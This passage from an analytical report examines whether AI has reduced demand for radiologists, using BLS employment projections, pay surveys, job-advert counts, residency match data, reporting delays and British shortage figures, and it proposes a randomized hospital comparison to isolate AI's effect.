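A count of radiologists means little without a comparison, because employment is rising in most of health care. The table shows employment growth in the years after Hinton's forecast for which AMA figures are available, and the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects for 2025 to 2035. The past figures for health care and for all jobs also come from BLS.

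| Group | Growth, 2015–19 | Projected growth, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2.0% | 3% |
| All physicians | about 4.6% | 4% |
| Radiologic and MRI technologists | | 5% |
| Health care and social assistance | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| All jobs | 6.1% | 3.5% |

The number of radiologists grew less than half as fast as the number of physicians overall. If it had kept pace, there would have been about 960 more radiologists in 2019. The timing does not fit AI, or students taking Hinton's advice, as the cause of that shortfall. Radiologists' share of all physicians peaked at 4.55 percent in 2010 and had fallen to 4.37 percent by 2015, the year before his forecast. It then fell a little more slowly, to 4.26 percent in 2019. Handel points out that the number of radiologists also depends on what insurers pay for imaging, how fast the population ages and when radiologists retire.

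The number of technologists, who take the scans, is a useful check on the survey because it is more than eight times the number of radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* lists 216,380 radiologic technologists, with a relative standard error of 1.1 percent. The count was 221,170 in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics), 223,460 in 2024 and 230,490 in 2025. So the survey's count of technologists rose slightly while its count of radiologists apparently fell by a fifth. This doesn't prove that the radiologists stayed, since software could in theory have read the extra scans, but the rules and adoption figures described earlier make that explanation very unlikely.

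Health care as a whole is a poor comparison group for radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects private health care and social assistance to add over 2.2 million jobs by 2035, more than any other sector and about 37 percent of all new jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026). But much of that growth is in home care for older people. Services for the elderly and people with disabilities account for 625,400 of the new jobs, and the fastest-growing occupation in the economy is nurse practitioner, at 41 percent. Some health care occupations are expected to shrink. BLS expects 4.9 percent fewer medical transcriptionists in 2034 than in 2024 because software can now transcribe speech.

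Physicians are the better comparison, but their number, like that of radiologists, depends mostly on how many finish training and how many retire. When hospitals already have more posts than applicants, a fall in demand would first reduce the number of unfilled posts, and the number of radiologists might not change for years.

### What BLS projects for radiologists

BLS projected that radiologist jobs would grow by 2.7 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 28,200 to 29,000, which ranks radiologists 402nd of 832 occupations. News reports have incorrectly given that projection as 5 percent. The projections published in August 2026 show growth of 3 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 28,700 jobs to 29,600. BLS gives the increase as 1,000 rather than 900 because it rounds each figure separately.

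The 5 percent may come from a mix-up with radiologic technologists, for whom BLS does project 5 percent growth in its latest figures. The career page *Radiologists* is another possible source. It shows 5.2 percent growth from 2025 to 2035, but it starts from about 32,450 jobs, so its figures can't come from BLS.

The difference between 3 and 5 percent is about 600 jobs, and the whole projected increase is smaller than one standard error of the survey it is based on. BLS advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes, and by those measures it expects the number of radiologists to grow slowly, at about the same rate as jobs in general.

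Christensen and colleagues project faster growth, to 47,119 radiologists in 2055 if the number of residency positions stops rising after 2024. That is 25.7 percent more than in 2023, or about 7 percent a decade. Their model adds new residents and subtracts radiologists who leave, so it estimates supply regardless of demand. A large fall in demand caused by AI would affect the projection only if it changed how many people train or retire.

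### What the BLS projection assumes about AI

BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance in line with past experience. It accepts that AI could speed up productivity growth. But if productivity rose equally in every industry, its method would project higher output and the same number of jobs. To project fewer radiologists, BLS would need to know how much more AI helps some industries than others, and it says it has no data on that. It adjusts its projections for individual occupations conservatively, "where there is convincing evidence for a change".

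In its article on the 2024–34 projections, BLS lists radiologists among the health occupations that AI affects, because they are adding it to their existing detection software and working more efficiently. It expects strong demand for health care to outweigh this effect. But it doesn't publish the size of the efficiency gain it assumed, so we can't check that judgement against trials of the tools.

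If imaging grows by 2 percent a year, there will be about 22 percent more scans in 2035. By the break-even formula from the previous section, the time per scan would have to fall by about 16 percent for the projected 3 percent more radiologists to read them in the same working week. If imaging grows by 4 percent a year, the time per scan would have to fall by about 30 percent. The projection is therefore compatible with a good deal of help from AI, but also with very little if radiologists work longer hours or patients wait longer for reports.

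BLS says that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. A forecast that software will read most scans unaided by 2035 assumes such an advance, so the 3 percent figure is not evidence against it. The figure is better used as a baseline for what would happen if AI changed radiology about as gradually as earlier technologies changed other jobs.

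### How earlier warnings about jobs turned out

Handel tested whether occupations that writers on automation had described as threatened were shrinking. He collected 27 such occupations, including truck drivers, cashiers, translators and computer programmers, from well-known works and compared the BLS projections for 2008 to 2018 with what happened.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
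|---|---|---|
| The whole group | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Surgeons, except ophthalmologists | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

As a group, the threatened occupations grew slightly faster than all jobs, which grew by 6.6 percent. Occupations threatened mainly by new AI and robots grew by 13.9 percent, while those that older software had already affected grew by only 2.7 percent. Handel found little sign that job losses were speeding up or that AI had broken with earlier trends.

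AI was not the main cause of the large falls in the table. BLS researchers attribute the decline in programmers mostly to companies moving the work abroad, and the decline in telemarketers to caller ID and "do not call" lists. Handel doubts that robots caused the 30 percent fall in surgeons over ten years. That fall also suggests that BLS counts of medical specialists may be unreliable, because a real loss of that size would have been a national emergency.

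Handel discussed radiologists separately, using the AMA figures because BLS had no count he could use. He concluded, correctly, that AI would replace their work gradually at most and would be far from finished by 2026, Hinton's later deadline. The study is good evidence that the early warnings were premature. But its radiologist data stop in 2019, before most of the tools now on sale existed, so it is weak evidence about the next decade.

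His results also show how uncertain projections for single occupations are. BLS came within a third of a percentage point for the group as a whole because its errors cancelled out, but it was wrong by 38 points for programmers and 47 for surgeons. Small occupations are the most likely to change sharply. From 1999 to 2018, occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade held 13 percent of the jobs in occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, but only 5 percent of the jobs in those with more than 250,000. Radiologists are in the smaller category. If the projection for them is off by up to half as much as the one for programmers, their employment could fall by as much as 16 percent or rise by as much as 22 percent by 2035.

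## Judge whether AI has changed pay, vacancies or training places

American radiologists' pay is rising two to three times as fast as the average physician's, employers advertise thousands of posts, and training programmes fill nearly every place. If AI has reduced the demand for radiologists, the effect is not visible in these figures. But rising patient numbers, retirements and a limited number of training places could keep demand ahead of supply even if AI were already saving radiologists a lot of time. Nobody appears to have published a study that separates AI's effect on radiologists' jobs from these other causes.

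### Why the number of radiologists changes last

Because American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, nearly everyone who will qualify by 2031 has already started. If hospitals decided that AI had reduced their need for radiologists and cut training places by a tenth in 2027, about 125 fewer people would start each year, and the first of these smaller classes would finish in 2032. By the end of 2035 the country would have about 500 fewer radiologists than otherwise, or 1.3 percent of today's total, and an ordinary change in retirements could easily hide that difference.

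Hospitals would also give up their unfilled posts first, as noted earlier, so other signs should change sooner than the headcount.

| Sign | Expected change if AI cut the need for radiologists | What has happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work RVUs per hour | Rise | No recent national figures |
| Reporting delays | Shorten | Up 177 percent from 2014 to 2024 |
| Job adverts | Fall | Thousands of adverts, but no consistent series |
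| Pay | Slow down, perhaps after an early rise | Up 7 to 9 percent in 2025 |
| Applicants per training place | Fall | Down from about 2.0 in 2023 to 1.6 in 2026 |

### Output and reporting delays

Work RVUs per hour should respond first, because a scan is worth the same number of RVUs whether or not software helped read it. If a tool saved 5 percent of the time on every scan, and radiologists used that time to read more, their RVUs per hour of reading would rise by about 5 percent. RVUs per year are less useful, since they also rise when radiologists work longer days.

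Applied Radiology's *As Workloads Increase, Radiologists Participate in Less Resident Training* (2024) reports that the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology, tracked the relative value units (RVUs) of 35,595 radiologists, but only from 2008 to 2020. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites more recent data, a 25 percent rise in radiology caseloads between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3 percent a year, but this figure doesn't show how many hours the radiologists worked.

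The evidence on reporting delays is better. For outpatients in traditional Medicare, the average time between a scan and its interpretation rose from 2 hours 11 minutes in 2014 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2023, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports a further 27 percent rise in 2024, which would bring the average to nearly six hours. AuntMinnie puts the 2024 rise at 33 percent, but both give the 177 percent rise over the decade mentioned earlier.

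Delays can reveal small changes in capacity because unread scans pile up. Suppose a department receives 1,000 scans a day and can read 990. After 100 days, 1,000 scans are waiting, and a new one waits about a day to be read. A tool that saved 1 percent of radiologists' time would stop the queue growing. An effect that small would never show up in the employment surveys.

In 2024 the delays rose 49 percent for ultrasound and 35 percent for X-rays, but only 12 percent for CT and 4.5 percent for MRI. The smaller rise for CT is weak evidence that AI reduced delays, even though many triage tools work on CT scans. CT had the largest rise over the decade, at 381 percent, and triage tools mostly reorder urgent scans, which few outpatients have. Christoph Wald, one of the researchers, suggested that practices may have given CT and MRI priority.

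### Where the $571,000 comes from

The pay figure comes from a survey by Medscape, a medical news site. Nearly 6,000 physicians answered, but only about 177 were radiologists, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The figure covers full-time physicians' salaries, bonuses and other income such as profit-sharing contributions.

The 9 percent rise is uncertain because only 177 radiologists answered. Assuming their incomes have a standard deviation of about $200,000, the average has a standard error of about $15,000, or 2.6 percent of the average. If the previous year's survey was about as large, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise is roughly 2 to 16 percent.

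Doximity, an online network for physicians, put radiologists' average pay at $571,749 in 2024, up 7.5 percent (Allegretto, 2025). That is almost the same as the first survey's figure for 2025. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that Doximity's next survey showed a further rise of 6.6 percent, to about $610,000 in 2025, nearly $40,000 above the first survey's figure for that year. Because of this gap, it is better to use only one of the surveys to track pay over time. Doximity's is probably the better choice, since it received more than 37,000 physician responses in 2024 alone.

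In both surveys, radiologists' pay rose faster than the average physician's. Medscape found that pay for all physicians rose about 3 percent, from $374,000 to $386,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician compensation up 3% in 2025, but not all specialties saw raises*. Doximity's 2024 figures show a 3.7 percent rise. But radiologists aren't unusual among highly paid specialists. Medscape found a 10 percent rise for cardiologists, 9 percent for ophthalmologists, and 8 percent for emergency physicians, anaesthetists and orthopaedic surgeons. Whatever is raising pay in these specialties is probably raising radiologists' pay too.

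Rising pay doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Many radiologists earn more when they produce more RVUs, so one who reads 10 percent more scans with AI may earn up to 10 percent more, as long as there are enough scans to read. Pay would fall only later, if hospitals needed fewer radiologists. The pay figures are good evidence that there is no surplus of radiologists now, but we can learn little from them about how much work AI does.

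### Where the 4,333 open posts come from

RadBoard, a recruitment platform for radiologists, collected 4,333 job adverts from about 18 job boards in the first quarter of 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*. Recruiters had placed 369 of the adverts, and some of these may have been for posts that hospitals were also advertising.

Renken (2026), in *Locum Tenens Radiologist Staffing for Hospital Imaging Programs and Imaging Centers*, gives 130 days as the average time to fill a permanent post and credits the figure to AAPPR, an association of physician recruiters. Medicus Healthcare Solutions' *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage* gives a median of 188 days. A few very long searches usually pull the average above the median, but here the average is lower, so the two figures probably describe different sets of searches. Both publications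 come from firms that supply temporary radiologists and so benefit when hospitals expect a long wait.

If 4,333 posts were open at any one time and each took 130 days to fill, employers would fill about 12,200 posts a year. That is equal to about a third of all American radiologists, which is implausibly high, so some of the adverts must be duplicates or never lead to a hire.

RadBoard's later work supports this. RT Medical reports that RadBoard researcher Kirill Lopatin examined 20,800 adverts over 78 days and found that at least 47 percent were duplicates, leaving about 11,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that RadBoard counted 7,469 active adverts in May 2026, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. The increase from 4,333 to 7,469 to 11,000 doesn't mean that vacancies more than doubled, because the counts cover different periods and may cover different sites. In 2025 Jing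 and colleagues found only 1,930 posts on the American College of Radiology's job board.

Lopatin's study also showed that hiring is much harder in some places than in others. In Nebraska, 68 percent of open adverts were more than two months old, compared with 14 percent in New York. Jobs in the slow markets paid about $550,000, which was $175,000 less than in the fast ones. Part of the shortage is therefore that too few radiologists will move to certain places for the pay on offer. AI, higher pay or remote reading could each relieve that.

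### The 2026 residency match

Each March the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns medical graduates to training posts. Reicher (2026) reports in *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* that diagnostic radiology offered 1,241 places, 31 more than in 2025, and that the share filled fell from 98.4 to 97.6 percent. Reicher runs Synthesis Health, a radiology software company.

The percentages look right, but 1,241 is probably the number of places that programmes filled, not the number they offered. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counts 1,230 places offered in 2025 and 20 left unfilled, so 1,210 were filled. That is 98.4 percent of 1,230 and exactly 31 fewer than 1,241. If Reicher's figure for 2026 is also the number filled, programmes offered about 1,272 places and left about 31 empty. APDR had forecast 1,255 to 1,280 places, with 30 to 40 unfilled.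 NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2026* (2026) gives the official count for each specialty.

NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) shows that the fill rate across all specialties fell by 0.8 points, to 93.5 percent. Radiology's fill rate fell by the same amount, so its fall is not a sign of AI. Radiology programmes still fill a larger share of their places than programmes in general.

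The number of applicants has changed more. APDR publishes the ratio of places to applicants, from which we can estimate how many people applied.

| Match year | Places offered | Applicants (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 2,000 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 1,830 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 1,790 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 1,900 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 2,180 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 2,350 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 2,280 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 2,160 |
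| 2026 | about 1,272 | 2,070 |

The number of applicants fell to a low in 2020, four years after Hinton's advice, then rose by nearly a third in three years and has since fallen by 12 percent. Students applied for the 2023 match around the time ChatGPT came out, so fear of AI could explain the latest fall. The interventional radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about this. But the number of applicants also fell and recovered before ChatGPT came out, and there were more applicants in 2026 than in 2018.

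The fall has hardly affected the future supply of radiologists, because there are still 1.6 applicants for each place. The number of places matters more, and hospitals keep adding them. Radiology training places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to Yale research reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. (This total is higher than APDR's, probably because it includes interventional programmes.) Hospitals would have less reason to add places if they expected AI to reduce their need for radiologists within a few years, although residents also provide useful labour while they train.

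### How large the shortage is

Britain has the most complete count because the head of every radiology department replied to the Royal College of Radiologists' latest census. The shortfall in 2025 was 32 percent, equivalent to 2,313 full-time consultants (fully qualified specialists). It was 29 percent in 2024, and the college forecasts 40 percent by 2030, although its method has changed over time. Shortfalls in England range from 22 percent in London to 43 percent in the North East.

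Over the past five years the workforce grew by 3.9 percent a year, compared with the 5.9 percent given earlier for complex imaging. If those rates continued, radiologists would have to become about 1.9 percent more productive each year to stop the shortfall growing (1.059 ÷ 1.039 = 1.019). After five years, they would need to spend about 9 percent less time per scan, a saving below the low end of Langlotz's range. A modest time saving would therefore be enough to stabilise the British shortage, but AI would have to be used for far more of the work than it is now.

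Vacancies are a misleading measure of Britain's radiologist shortage. Recruitment freezes affected 38 percent of departments in 2025, twice as many as the year before, because hospitals were short of money. A department with a freeze may have thousands of unread scans but advertise no jobs. Hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff that year, which the Royal College of Radiologists says would pay for more than enough consultants to fill the shortage. Nearly a million scan results in England still took more than a month, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

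The Neiman Institute expects the shortage of radiologists in the United States to stay about the same. It projects 25.7 percent more radiologists by 2055, or 20.9 percent if they keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic, according to the American College of Radiology. Both figures are within the 17 to 27 percent by which the institute expects imaging to grow. The Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, projects that the country will have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038. If AI cut the hours needed by a tenth, it would close that gap.

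The British and American percentages aren't comparable, because the estimated size of a shortage depends on how much imaging people think patients should have. In *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, Brady, Loewe and colleagues (2025) found no agreed figure across the European Union for how many scans a population needs or how many reports a radiologist should write. Pay and waiting times are better evidence of a shortage, because they can be measured without a staffing standard.

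### Other explanations, and which way each one pushes

| Cause | Evidence | Effect on vacancies and pay | Effect on number of radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and older patients | Americans aged 65 and over increased 38.6 percent from 2010 to 2020 | Up | Up, if hospitals can find them |
| Limits on training places | Medicare has capped the number of residents it funds at 1996 levels since 1997 | Up | Down |
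| Retirements and other departures | 32 percent of US radiologists are over 55 | Up | Down |
| Remote work and shorter hours | At least 16 percent of US radiologists work part-time | Up for on-site jobs, unclear overall | Little change, but fewer hours |

Jing and colleagues give the figures in this table. Most of these causes raise vacancies and pay, whereas AI would lower them if it replaced radiologists. They could therefore hide an effect of AI, but they couldn't easily be mistaken for one.

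Departures have probably had more effect than the limit on training. The share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. For a workforce of about 37,500, that increase means roughly 525 more departures a year, while the yearly number of training places was only 359 higher in 2025 than in 2010. Most of the rise in departures came before the pandemic. Brady and colleagues estimate that 19 percent of radiologists in the 17 European countries that supplied age data will reach retirement age within five years.

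Heavy workloads may make people leave their jobs, too. Radiology Business' *‘Remarkable’: Radiologists’ turnover odds double in short span* reports that, in a Neiman Institute study of more than 39,000 radiologists, job changes became less common as workload rose to about 13,380 work RVUs a year, and more common above that. For academic radiologists, the turning point was 8,820. A shortage can therefore get worse as those who stay take on more work until some of them leave.

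Remote work can make it easier or harder for a hospital to fill its radiology posts. A hospital in Nebraska can hire a radiologist in Florida to read its scans, which makes it easier to share radiologists across the country. But the hospital still needs somebody on site for procedures and now has to compete with employers who let people work from home. In the RadBoard data that AuntMinnie describes, nearly half of the posts at radiology groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote, compared with 13 percent at hospital systems. RSNA's *Recruitment and retention tactics* adds that as salaries rise, new radiologists can afford to work fewer hours. Higher pay can therefore reduce the supply of radiologists' hours.

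### A comparison that could isolate AI

To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They could take 40 hospitals that all want report-drafting software and draw lots to decide which 20 install it in 2027 and which 20 in 2029. Before and after 2027, they would record RVUs per hour, reporting delays, unfilled posts and pay offers at all 40.

Suppose unfilled posts went from 12 to 11 percent of all posts at the early hospitals and from 12 to 14 percent at the late ones. The software's estimated effect would be a fall of three percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the early hospitals would conclude that AI had almost no effect.

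Drawing lots matters because hospitals would otherwise choose when to buy. AI will seem to cause vacancies if the most understaffed hospitals buy first, and to reduce them if the richest do, because rich hospitals recruit more easily. Without a lottery, researchers would have to show that the two groups were following the same trends before either bought the software. Because hospitals share a labour market, the late group would find it easier to recruit if the early group hired fewer people, and the comparison would understate AI's effect on vacancies.

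The number of jobs at each hospital is too coarse a measure to show the effect of today's tools. In the earlier example, AI saved less than 0.4 percent of radiologists' working hours, which is less than a tenth of one post in a department of 20. Even Northwestern's drafting system, which would save about 1.6 percent of hours if used on every X-ray, would free only about a third of a post. Researchers should look at RVUs per hour first.

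No published study appears to have made this comparison for radiologists' jobs. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* (Achour, Zapata and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 papers found in a search up to March 2024. Twelve relied on secondary data, and none of the findings listed in the review is a measurement of hiring, pay or vacancies. The review also gives a projected US shortage of 122,000 radiologists by 2032, more than three times as many as the country has. Jing and colleagues give nearly the same number, 121,900, as a forecast for physicians of all kinds.

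Another approach is to compare subspecialties. If AI were holding down demand for people who read scans, radiologists who do procedures should do better. Doximity's survey shows that pay in 2025 rose 10.8 percent for interventional radiologists, to $634,658, and 6.6 percent for radiology. First-year training places in interventional radiology rose from 52 to 70 in the 2026 match (AuntMinnie, 2026), while diagnostic places grew more slowly.

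One year of pay data from one survey can't show whether AI caused this pattern. We would expect the same pattern if AI had begun to reduce the value of reading, but a simpler explanation is that half of American radiologists no longer do any procedures, so those who do can ask for more. Subspecialties also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of paediatric radiologists fell by 7 percent between 2016 and 2023 while the profession as a whole grew, and the American College of Radiology discusses this as a problem of people leaving, not of AI.

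### What studies of the whole economy add

Broady and colleagues looked for effects of AI across all occupations. In occupations that score high on Microsoft's measure, they found that pay rose between 2019 and 2024, in addition to the job growth described earlier. Wages also rose at every level of Frey and Osborne's automation risk. They conclude that exposure doesn't translate directly into job losses, at least in the short run.

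Studies like this are of little use for judging AI's effect on radiologists, who hold only about 0.02 percent of American jobs. The averages would hardly move even if every radiologist lost their job. The exposure scores are also weak for this occupation, for the reasons given earlier. The study period ends in 2024, when the government's survey showed the drop in radiologists that was probably a measurement error.

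Results for writers or programmers could differ greatly from results for radiologists, even if AI were equally good at all three jobs. An employer who finds that software can write marketing copy may hire fewer writers the next month, but a hospital that finds software can read mammograms still needs a physician to interpret them and may already have several unfilled posts.

### Two ways to read the shortage

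Many commentators take the shortage as proof that AI hasn't replaced radiologists, and the evidence on jobs supports them well. Pay is rising, scans wait longer for a reading, and programmes keep adding training places, none of which would be likely if hospitals had too many radiologists. AI could still have saved radiologists some work.

Others argue that AI has cut the work per scan and that growing demand hides the effect. This must be true to some degree, since some tools do save time. If AI saves 0.4 percent of hours, as in the earlier example, the country would need about 150 more radiologists without it. If the saving were ten times larger, it would need about 1,500 more, which is still fewer than the shortage of 2,450 radiologists in a federal projection for 2027 cited by Medicus.

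Reporting delays are the best evidence against a much larger hidden effect of AI, at least up to 2024. Imaging per Medicare patient grew by 3.3 percent that year, and the number of radiologists has been growing by 1 to 2 percent a year. If AI had saved an additional 5 percent of radiologists' time in 2024, delays should have shortened unless radiologists cut their hours, but delays rose by more than a quarter. This evidence doesn't cover the report-drafting products that companies launched in 2025 and 2026.

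AI might instead have increased demand for radiologists. Reicher says that triage tools in emergency departments have led to more findings for radiologists to review and more hospital admissions, and that companies sell the tools to hospitals partly for that reason. If this happens often, AI has caused some of the shortage.
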